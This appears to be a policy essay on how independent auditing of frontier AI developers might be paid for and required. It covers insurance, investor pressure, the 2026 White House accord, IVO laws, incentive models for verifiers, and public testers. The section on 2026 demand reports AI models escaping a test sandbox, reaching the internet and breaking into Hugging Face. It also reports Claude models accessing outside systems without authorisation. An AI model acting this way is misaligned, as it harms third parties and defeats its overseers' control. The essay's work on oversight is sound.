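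People who accept these objections have suggested several ways to cover the largest losses. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme for developers whose models exceed a threshold of "effective compute", a measure of the computing used in training. Developers would pay a risk-based fee for each training run. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which is easy to measure. But if the fee depended only on compute, careful and careless developers who used the same amount would pay the same fee, and passing an audit would not lower it.

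AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money, which a separate legal entity holds as collateral, and the developer pays them regular interest. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the collateral goes towards the losses and the investors lose it. Investors would want to know how likely a catastrophe is, so they might commission their own evaluations. The event that triggers payment may not match the actual damage, a weakness that Tomei and colleagues say the CrowdStrike incident illustrated.

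Developers could also insure one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses making each developer bear part of the cost of its rivals' catastrophes, which would give each a reason to monitor the others. They might then set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest US law firms have done. The small number of developers would be an advantage here, because the people who best understand the technology would be checking each other's work. But developers that hesitate to show trade secrets to a non-profit would hesitate even more to show them to a competitor, and the mutual would have no obvious reason to tell the public what it found.

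### Investors

The history of accounting is the best evidence that investors can create demand for audits before the law requires them. Bourveau and colleagues found that most US public companies had hired auditors before the federal mandate. But the change took more than three decades, and the holdouts tended to be larger companies. The leading AI developers are large, have no trouble raising money, and release major models several times a year.

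The accountants also checked figures that investors used directly to value shares, whereas much of what a safety auditor looks for is harm to third parties.

Investor demand may grow as ownership spreads. *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (The Business Times) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed confidential paperwork to sell shares to the public. Jensen and Meckling's theory predicts that companies will accept more monitoring when they do this. Securities law will require both companies to have their accounts audited, but that audit does not test whether a model can evade its safeguards. The article also raises the question of how investors who want profits would react to slower development. Shareholders may not want a safety audit if they think it will delay a product.

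### What raised demand in 2026

Demand for outside evaluators rose sharply in September 2026, after a series of accidents. AI models being tested at OpenAI escaped a confined environment, connected to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Anthropic reported that its Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation in four cases, and Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

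Employees added to the pressure. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help slow the automation of AI development. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

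On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess both finished models and the training process. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise that day (*‘We must slow the pace’*, Financial Express, 2026). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied without making a pledge. Musk wrote that Amodei was "right", and Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

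AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their joint evaluation effort. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, nearly three times the total commitments METR announced in August.

On September 29 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have both an internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and give the reports to an independent board committee. The accord has no legal force and no penalties, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. It also doesn't name any auditors or set technical standards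 for them.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on at a meeting with officials on December 3. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

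### Market demand or political pressure?

Some of this looks like unravelling. Before the accord existed, one developer volunteered for scrutiny and its closest rival matched the offer within hours. Both companies were preparing to sell shares. The accord's text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), refers to building "trust with customers and the public".

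Amodei believes a version of the market argument in which the main pressure comes from job candidates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them. He says other companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits do this, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He is describing his own company's influence, so he may overstate it. But the mechanism is plausible in a concentrated industry, because a researcher can choose between developers more easily than a customer who needs the best model can.

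The evidence for political pressure is stronger. Amodei justified his September proposals by citing the Hugging Face incident and the speed at which AI was improving itself. He mentioned no customer, insurer or investor who had asked for an audit. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* places the accord in the run-up to the November elections, when more than seven in ten voters in a Quinnipiac poll preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. Until then, the administration had distrusted the evaluators, and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The companies also faced a legal threat. The Federal Trade Commission disclosed on September 30 that it had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others for weeks.

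A more cynical explanation is that the big developers want audits because they can afford them and their competitors can't. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the signatories already had all four layers of control, and that turning the accord into law would burden smaller rivals that don't. Amodei's call for legislation that includes auditing and embedded evaluators fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with the simpler one that he doesn't expect the market to produce enough auditing by itself.

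Political pressure could still create a lasting market. Customers and insurers may come to expect audits once all the big developers have them, and evaluators may use the money to develop better tests. But the developers have promised only to hire an auditor by December 31. If all six do so, a customer comparing them will learn almost nothing from it, just as buyers learn nothing from Lizzeri's certificate that every seller can get. To tell a careful developer from a careless one, the customer would need to know what the auditors examined and what they found. Developers and auditors are still negotiating over that. In October, Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic had since become more open.

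## The case for required audits by licensed private firms

A developer that misses the accord's December 31 deadline will face some bad publicity but no penalty. People who hold the third view want the law to require audits. The government would decide what result developers must achieve, and licensed IVOs would compete to check whether developers achieve it.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, base their case for required audits on the accidents of the summer of 2026. Anthropic's models had broken into outside companies months earlier, and Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar accident. The public learned about both accidents because the companies chose to disclose them. No outside institution would have discovered the accidents or could have required the companies to disclose them.

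Some supporters of required audits favor a law partly because it would create a market for auditing. Most people who understand the safety of leading AI models work for the companies that build them, and steady demand for required audits would give some of them a reason to leave and start verification firms. Insurers could then base their prices on independent findings without having to create the demand for evaluations themselves.

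A mandate would also make companies buy audits that are worth the cost for society but not for the company, like the $8 million audit in the worked example. But the benefit to society depends on the audit's quality, and a company that buys an audit only because it has to may prefer a bad one.

### Outcomes instead of rules

Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. The government sets only the target, because the list of required tests that a traditional regulator might write would soon be out of date. Companies must hire a private regulator to show that they meet the target, and can choose which one. The private regulators might have the power to fine companies, order audits or revoke licences.

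Fathom, a non-profit that Freedman runs and that has promoted IVOs across the United States, makes the same argument about speed. It thinks that nobody can write rules that keep up with the technology, but that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods if the government holds them responsible for results. Fathom says it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers.

Some versions of the idea are voluntary. Keller Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes a proposal from Fathom under which developers could opt in and receive partial protection from some lawsuits in return. Demand would depend on how much developers valued that protection, which might not be much if they expect to win in court.

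### Which laws create buyers

Most of the 2026 laws on AI auditing set standards for the people who sell audits but do not require developers to buy them.

| Law or code | Status | Who must buy | Who may sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Large developers, every year from 2028 | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Nobody | The state designates IVOs, but other auditors can still work |
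| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Nobody | Only registered auditors, from 2029, for audits tied to state law |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Nobody | Up to five approved IVOs, in a pilot |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in Congress | Large developers every year; very large ones at least every six months as well | Any competent third party for the yearly audit; only licensed IVOs for the six-monthly report |
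| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025 | Developers that sign it, with exceptions | Any adequately qualified independent evaluator |

Illinois has gone furthest. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the audit rule to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in one incident. Every year, an outside auditor must report on whether the developer has substantially complied and on the quality of its internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

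The audit mostly checks whether developers follow their own plans. The law specifies which subjects a plan must cover but not what level of safety it must achieve, so a developer can get a clean report by promising little and doing what it promised.

The penalty for skipping the audit is also small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the audit cost $8 million, as in the worked example, and each missed audit counted as one violation, a developer would save money by paying the fine every year. The leading developers probably won't do this, because it would look terrible and because both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law. The law therefore relies more on their concern for their reputations than on its fines.

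Illinois has created demand for AI audits but has done little to build a supply of auditors. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026), two founders of an AI assurance company, who would gain from a bigger profession, point out that the state has no licence, registry or disciplinary board for these auditors. Accounting firms know how to check a company against its own written controls but would have to add expertise in AI. Specialist evaluators have that expertise but mostly test models rather than company controls. The founders also think the law would rule out evaluators with research ties to developers, but it forbids only a "financial interest", which need not include unpaid research. It is less clear whether the term covers free computing, which METR accepts from the companies it evaluates.

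California did the reverse. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria for designating IVOs, including their expertise and how they manage conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The law states that no developer has to hire an IVO. The only incentive it offers is that a company can cite its audit in court as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

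A companion law sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, unregistered people may not sell audits of compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registration might make buyers trust auditors more, but it could also reduce the number of sellers in a market that still has few buyers. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the requirements, which may help accounting firms enter the market.

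Connecticut's pilot is voluntary too. Companies whose systems pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

California may soon require independent testing of AI. In September Newsom issued an executive order that moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). He also asked a group of experts whether developers should have to host IVOs on site, as TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports. On November 18 he released the group's recommendations,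 which call for the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The group, which included Hadfield, also wants IVOs to be licensed and the state to be able to revoke the licences. The recommendations are not yet law. Legislators return on December 7, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign any bill they pass.

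The European Union relies on a voluntary code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires them to evaluate their most capable models. Developers that sign the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models in addition to their own staff. They don't need independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and still couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot because there are only a few dozen evaluators in the world.

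### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license IVOs and would establish two levels of audit.

A large developer is one that, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a developer would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to retain an IVO to judge whether its safety practices are good enough. The IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes first. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic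 risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the two levels to checking that a student's essay answers the question, which is quick, and judging its argument, which takes much more work. He supports the bill but points out that the stricter level applies only to companies that meet both the revenue and spending tests. A company that had spent far more than $10 billion on research but had no product to sell would therefore escape it.

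The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is the kind of target Clark and Hadfield had in mind, but it leaves a great deal to the IVO's judgment. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and might cause a $1 trillion disaster. An IVO that put the chance of disaster at 1% would count $10 billion of expected harm and approve the model. Another that put it at 10% would count $100 billion and reject it. No existing test can show which estimate is right, and the developer would choose which IVO to hire.

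An IVO applying for a licence would have to submit its methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost that independence, seriously departed from its plan or failed to keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if models the IVO had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

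The bill's fines are much larger than those in Illinois. A developer that failed to hire an IVO could be fined up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, and a court could order it to comply. But the duty to hire one begins only a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client. If no suitable firm applied, the duty would never take effect.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains that the bill would also stop states from imposing new audit duties of this kind on developers, and lists the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. The Illinois law already lets developers comply by following a federal law with equivalent or stricter audits. Passing the bill would therefore replace the Illinois mandate with a federal one and leave California less room to add its own.

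LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. In September, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

Kalkar and colleagues object that almost all these laws concentrate on catastrophes and on the companies that build the largest models. A hospital or an employer also needs to know whether an AI tool works in its own setting, where harms are much more common. Some of the group work for organisations that might do this kind of evaluation. They are right that the laws leave this evaluation out, but a hospital has its own reasons to pay for a test. The case for requiring audits is strongest where harm falls on people who have no contract with anyone involved.

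### Paying for catches or paying for vigilance

A mandate brings in customers, but it doesn't make IVOs invest in good tests. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use game theory to study how a government could get IVOs to make that investment.

In their model, each IVO first decides whether to be good or bad. A good one pays for skilled staff and tools and has a decent chance of detecting unsafe work, while a bad one saves the money and detects nothing. AI companies see which kind they face and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. Unsafe development risks a disaster, but it is faster, and the first company to finish usually wins a large prize. If an IVO catches a company developing unsafely, the company has to slow down.

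The quality of an independent verification organization (IVO) matters only when companies would cut corners under a bad IVO but behave under a good one. If companies would cut corners even under a good IVO, it is too weak to deter them. A good IVO is unnecessary if they would behave even under a bad one.

An obvious way to reward good work is to pay a bounty for each unsafe company an IVO catches. A simplified version with made-up numbers shows the problem. Let g be the bounty, p the chance that a good IVO catches an unsafe company, and u the share of companies that are unsafe. If good tests cost $1 million per company more than the IVO earns in fees, its average profit per company, in millions, is

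g × p × u − 1

With a bounty of $3 million and a p of 0.8, the IVO makes money only if more than 42% of companies are unsafe. But companies can see that the IVO is good, so they become safer. The bounty pays the IVO for catching unsafe companies but not for deterring them, so as u falls towards zero, the IVO earns almost no bounties and loses nearly $1 million on each company. It then gives up its expensive tests, the companies notice, and they go back to neglecting safety.

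Bova and colleagues recommend a "vigilant incentive", in which the government pays every IVO unless it discovers that the IVO missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. With the same numbers, a good IVO whose companies all behave receives $3 million and keeps $2 million after costs. A bad IVO's companies cut corners, and it loses the payment if the government finds out, so being a good IVO is more profitable.

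Everything depends on the government finding out. Let q be the probability that it does. A bad IVO expects to keep g × (1 − q), so being good pays only if

g − 1 > g × (1 − q), which means q > 1/g

The government has to discover more than a third of the failures if the payment is $3 million, but only a tenth if it is $10 million, so larger payments can make up for weak supervision. Bova and colleagues warn against overly generous payments, however, because in their model these slow companies down even when the risks are low. They make an exception for cases where the external harm could be large.

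None of the American laws pays IVOs from public funds, but the FRONTIER Act's licence works in a similar way. An IVO keeps its licence, and the future developer fees that come with it, unless the Under Secretary finds that it missed something. The clause protecting an IVO that reported the problem fits the theory well, because it means the IVO is punished for failing to detect a problem but not for the developer's refusal to fix it.

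The Under Secretary would still need some way to discover the failures. The Act would let the official order an extra assessment at any time to check whether the result is the same. If only IVOs can do the extra assessment, the government will be relying on one private firm to find another's mistakes. Bova and colleagues conclude that vigilant incentives require the government itself to be good at monitoring the industry. King similarly wants Congress to invest heavily in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and notes that an earlier draft of the bill authorised $100 million a year for it. Licensed private firms may therefore reduce how much testing the government has to do, but it would still need its own testers.

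The model also leaves out an important part of the real market, which is that companies can shop around for a lenient IVO. It instead matches 50 companies with 50 IVOs. Under the FRONTIER Act, perhaps half a dozen very large developers would choose their own IVOs.

### What IVOs would compete on

Scholl, a policy researcher who studied the economics of AI at RAND, thinks this choice would ruin the scheme. A developer required to hire an IVO wants one that is quick, cheap and easy to satisfy. An IVO that does more than the government's minimum takes longer and charges more, so it loses clients. He compares IVOs to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which the government had also certified. Banks paid those agencies to rate packages of loans, and switched to a more compliant agency if they didn't like the rating.

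He adds that some customers may not mind a lax IVO. The buyer of a building wants strict fire codes because they could be caught in a fire. But most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people other than the product's buyer, so the buyer may see light checking as a sign that the developer put its effort into features.

Scholl wrote before the FRONTIER Act existed, and King's defence of the Act contains a reply. An IVO that does biased or shoddy work can lose its licence and so its whole business, a heavier punishment than the $745,000 fine that Scholl cites for the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange. Yet King accepts much of Scholl's description of the market. He expects developers to avoid IVOs that are slow, incompetent or expensive, and presents this as an incentive for excellence. The two disagree about whether fear of losing the licence would outweigh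 the pressure to please the client.

Economic theory gives some support to each of them. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (2005), Roland Strausz studied a certifier that a seller can bribe to approve a bad product. A certifier that takes the bribe loses its future profits once buyers find out and stop trusting it. It will therefore stay honest only if its prices are high, because otherwise it has little future profit to lose.

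Suppose there are six developers, and certifying each brings a profit of $5 million a year. At an interest rate of 10%, a certifier that serves all six is worth $300 million. If six certifiers have one client each, each certifier is worth $50 million. A developer that offered $100 million for a false report would tempt any of the six small certifiers but not the large one. If price competition then cut the profit to $1 million per client, anything over $10 million would tempt a small certifier. The bribe could be paid through a consulting contract.

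Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly. This is a problem for the third view, which relies on competition to improve the tests. Lizzeri finds that competition leads certifiers to reveal more, but that doesn't solve the problem, because his model assumes certifiers don't lie, though they may be vague.

Licensing can give IVOs a stronger reason to be honest, because revoking a dishonest firm's licence takes away its future profits sooner than buyers would. But the licence has to be valuable, so IVOs must be able to charge good prices and the government must not license too many of them. With half a dozen very large developers and two reports a year from each, the Act would require only about a dozen IVO reports annually, which might support a handful of firms.

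Having only a few IVOs makes each licence worth protecting, but the government may not dare to punish them. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few. If three IVOs each served two developers, revoking one licence would leave a third of the industry without a legally required assessor, and the other two IVOs might not have enough staff to take over. The Act's sponsors seem aware of the danger, since they would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

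Lawsuits would do little to help. Under the Act, people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. There is good reason to limit liability this way, because a firm that earns a few million dollars from an audit won't accept the risk of a $90 billion claim, and couldn't pay it anyway. But the limit means that losing its licence is almost the only threat an IVO faces.

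### A mandate that few employers visibly followed

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote to get a yearly independent audit for racial and gender bias. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found reports from 18 employers, or fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

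The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool. Others may have decided that the law didn't apply to theirs, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers can largely decide whether their tools do. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether an employer is exempt or breaking the law. An employer whose audit found bias would also have a reason to conclude that the law had never required the audit.

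Low compliance of this kind is less likely among AI developers. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act use computing power and money to define which developers must have an audit, and both provide for a public list of registered developers. An attorney general can quickly check half a dozen well-known companies. The more relevant warning is that a mandate creates less demand for audits than the number of companies it is meant to cover would suggest, particularly when companies decide for themselves whether they are covered and the penalties are small (New York's fines start at $500).

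AI developers are more likely to comply only on paper, with audits that find little, when the law requires the audits. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only to satisfy the law. Assessors then find it harder to win the cooperation they need to make deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind California's auditor register, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent superficial audits. Both could be right, since a detailed requirement can rule out the most superficial audits without making anyone inside the company want a thorough one.

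To keep developers from choosing lenient IVOs, California's experts want the state to consider assigning evaluations to IVOs itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Scholl had already objected to a similar idea, random assignment, arguing that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive better methods. This is true if assignment is purely random, because a good IVO would get no more work than a bad one. The state could instead give more work to IVOs whose past findings had held up. Developers would still have to buy audits, but IVOs would compete to satisfy officials rather than developers.

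## The case for evaluation by public bodies or from a common fund

People who hold the fourth view want the state to go beyond assigning evaluators to developers and pay the evaluators, do the testing itself, or both. Neither a government tester nor a private evaluator paid from a pooled fund depends on a developer for its next contract. Like a legal mandate, either arrangement could also lead to audits that are worth their cost to society but not to the developer.

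### What governments do in other industries

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes to see when governments conduct the audits themselves. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the European Union's regime for large online platforms.

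Stein and colleagues divided each audit into three jobs (developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it) and recorded who did each one. In nuclear cybersecurity, aviation, medical software and online platforms, public bodies took part in all three. In accounting, credit ratings, radio devices and power grids, they only helped to develop the rules. Stein and colleagues scored each industry on seven factors to explain the difference.

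| Factor | What they used to measure it |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risks | Length of the international technical standards, and the share still in development |
| Possible harm to outsiders | Likelihood and impact of a comparable accident in the UK's National Risk Register |
| Cost of verification | How invasive the tests are |
| Sensitivity of the information | The strictest secrecy rules that apply to it |
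| Market concentration | The Herfindahl index |
| Rarity of the skills | Typical salary |
| Public attention | Number of Google News results |

Each factor scored 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high). Nuclear cybersecurity averaged about 2.7 and aviation 2.4, while company accounts and radio devices averaged 1.4. Public bodies generally did more in the industries with high scores.

They derived a three-step procedure for governments from this pattern. The first step is to ask how critical an audit is, which depends on the first four factors in the table. A critical audit needs an independent auditor, meaning a public body or someone it appoints. The second step is to ask who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. This matters more when the audit is less critical or there are a great many audits. The third step is to pick the type of auditor that fits both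 answers.

Severe and poorly understood risks are a reason to use public auditors, because a private auditor that wants repeat business may be lenient, and outsiders would suffer from its mistakes. Stein and colleagues would let companies choose their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. Public auditors are also better suited to tests that produce sensitive information, such as how to get a model's help with a biological weapon, because a government can restrict the results to people with security clearances.

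Market concentration matters because it affects the workload. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares, in percentage points. For AI, Stein and colleagues assumed two companies with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each:

2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875

The small number of leading AI developers makes it hard for customers to insist on audits, but it also makes it easier for a government to carry them out. No regulator could examine every type of radio device, but half a dozen AI developers release few enough leading models that even a slow public body might test them all.

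They recommend that public bodies participate directly in testing for critical risks, especially where testers need access to a model's inner workings. Under government oversight, private firms could audit companies' governance and most of their security, and run standard tests that need only user access. This is compatible with licensing IVOs for the more routine work.

Stein and colleagues assume that oversight is effective when the type of auditor suits the conditions in the industry, and did not directly measure how well any of the nine regimes works. Their evidence therefore shows that governments do more of the auditing in industries that resemble AI, but not that they do it better than private firms would.

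Stein and colleagues gave credit ratings a low score for harm to outsiders and an average of 1.5, which would suggest that private raters are suitable. Yet Scholl cites the rating agencies' inflated ratings as a warning, and the 2008 financial crisis hurt many outsiders. AI's average could be anywhere from 1.7, which is below power-grid cybersecurity, to 2.86, which is above nuclear. The recommendation therefore depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is, though the break-ins of 2026 make the bottom of that range harder to defend.

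### How many people it would take

In one of two estimates of the staff needed, Stein and colleagues divided the number of people who do audit work at each existing regulator by the revenue of the industry it oversees, then multiplied by $25 billion, the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024. The aviation regulator had about 1,820 such staff for a $63 billion industry, or 29 per billion dollars. That ratio implies about 720 people for AI, which they widened to a range of 600 to 900. The same method gave 100 to 200 people based on medical device regulation and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity regulation. They concluded that a country like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff if AI's risks and market concentration stayed high.

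They call these figures rough and acknowledge that an industry's size may not reflect its need for audits. If AI revenue grew to $100 billion, the aviation ratio would imply 2,400 to 3,600 people, even with the same six companies releasing the same number of models. The nuclear figure is especially uncertain because it is scaled up from about 36 people.

The low figure for accounting, fewer than 30, is also misleading. It comes from two SEC officials who deal with the appointments and budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, and it excludes the PCAOB's own staff. Leaving the audits to private firms saves the government less than the comparison suggests, because somebody still has to inspect the auditors.

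For the second estimate, Stein and colleagues asked 11 specialists from developers, regulators, universities and non-profits how many people it would take to evaluate one model. If the risks proved severe, they estimated 10 to 100 people for a month for each of four jobs: attacks by expert testers, tests for dangerous tendencies, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its wider effects on society. That is 40 to 400 people in total, who would work all year if a new model arrived every month. Auditing a company's risk management documents would take one or two people a few weeks. The estimates for testing are very wide, but they are roughly similar to those from the regulators.

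### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is the better funded of the two main government testers. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its budget at about £66 million a year, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the institute has more than three times as many staff as its American counterpart. The documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. This is better evidence that a government can build a competent testing team than any comparison with aviation.

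The British institute has no direct regulatory powers, so it can't compel a developer to hand over a model or fix a fault. It exerts influence through the rest of the government. For example, it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The administration recently renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Transformer also counts half of a two-year, $10 million government loan, which brings the total to about $15 million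 this year.

With this money, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024. Developers frequently give it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so it can see what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. But the agreements are voluntary, and no law requires developers to act on the results.

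President Trump kept participation voluntary in an executive order he signed on June 2. The order invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Earlier drafts reportedly said 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The text rules out using the order to create compulsory licensing or preclearance (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The Treasury and the security agencies lead the scheme and need only consult NIST.

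More money would let the two institutes test more thoroughly, but only a law could guarantee them access to models. They now depend on developers' goodwill for that access, as METR does.

### How a pooled fund would work

A pooled fund would leave testing to private evaluators but change where their fees come from. Industry has done something similar before. Koivula and Tlaie recall that after a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into the TÜV inspection companies. But its founders had a stronger selfish reason to pay than AI developers do, because an exploding boiler wrecks its owner's factory.

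Koivula and Tlaie propose a voluntary fund for AI that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start. Kalkar and colleagues want a compulsory one and cite the levy that pays for the PCAOB as a precedent.

| | Koivula and Tlaie | Kalkar and colleagues | PCAOB levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Leading AI companies, perhaps with help from donors | Leading developers, and later companies that adopt AI | Public companies and broker-dealers |
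| Is it compulsory? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Basis of the charge | 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI | Expected workload, on a sliding scale | A fee set under federal law |
| Who picks the evaluator | The fund | A separately governed fund administrator | Each company picks its own auditor |
| Who controls the budget | An independent non-profit | The administrator, with a publicly accountable body's approval | The PCAOB, with the SEC's approval |

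Under the Koivula and Tlaie formula, a company that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million, and one that spent $19 billion would pay $9.5 million. Six developers within that range would together contribute roughly $60 million to $300 million a year, or 6 to 30 times the American centre's regular budget. The fund would also rotate evaluators who work with a single company to keep them from becoming too attached to it.

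The fee Kalkar and colleagues propose would depend on how many model families a company has, how much it changes them, what access evaluators need and how complex the work is. They give no percentage. The law would require payment in advance and allow legal action against companies that didn't pay. Neither developers nor evaluators would have any role in governing the fund administrator, which would sit under the body that decides who qualifies as an IVO.

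The administrator would divide the money into five accounts. The largest would pay for ordinary evaluation. A second would be a reserve for investigating incidents and repeating tests, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The other three would pay for new methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and administration.

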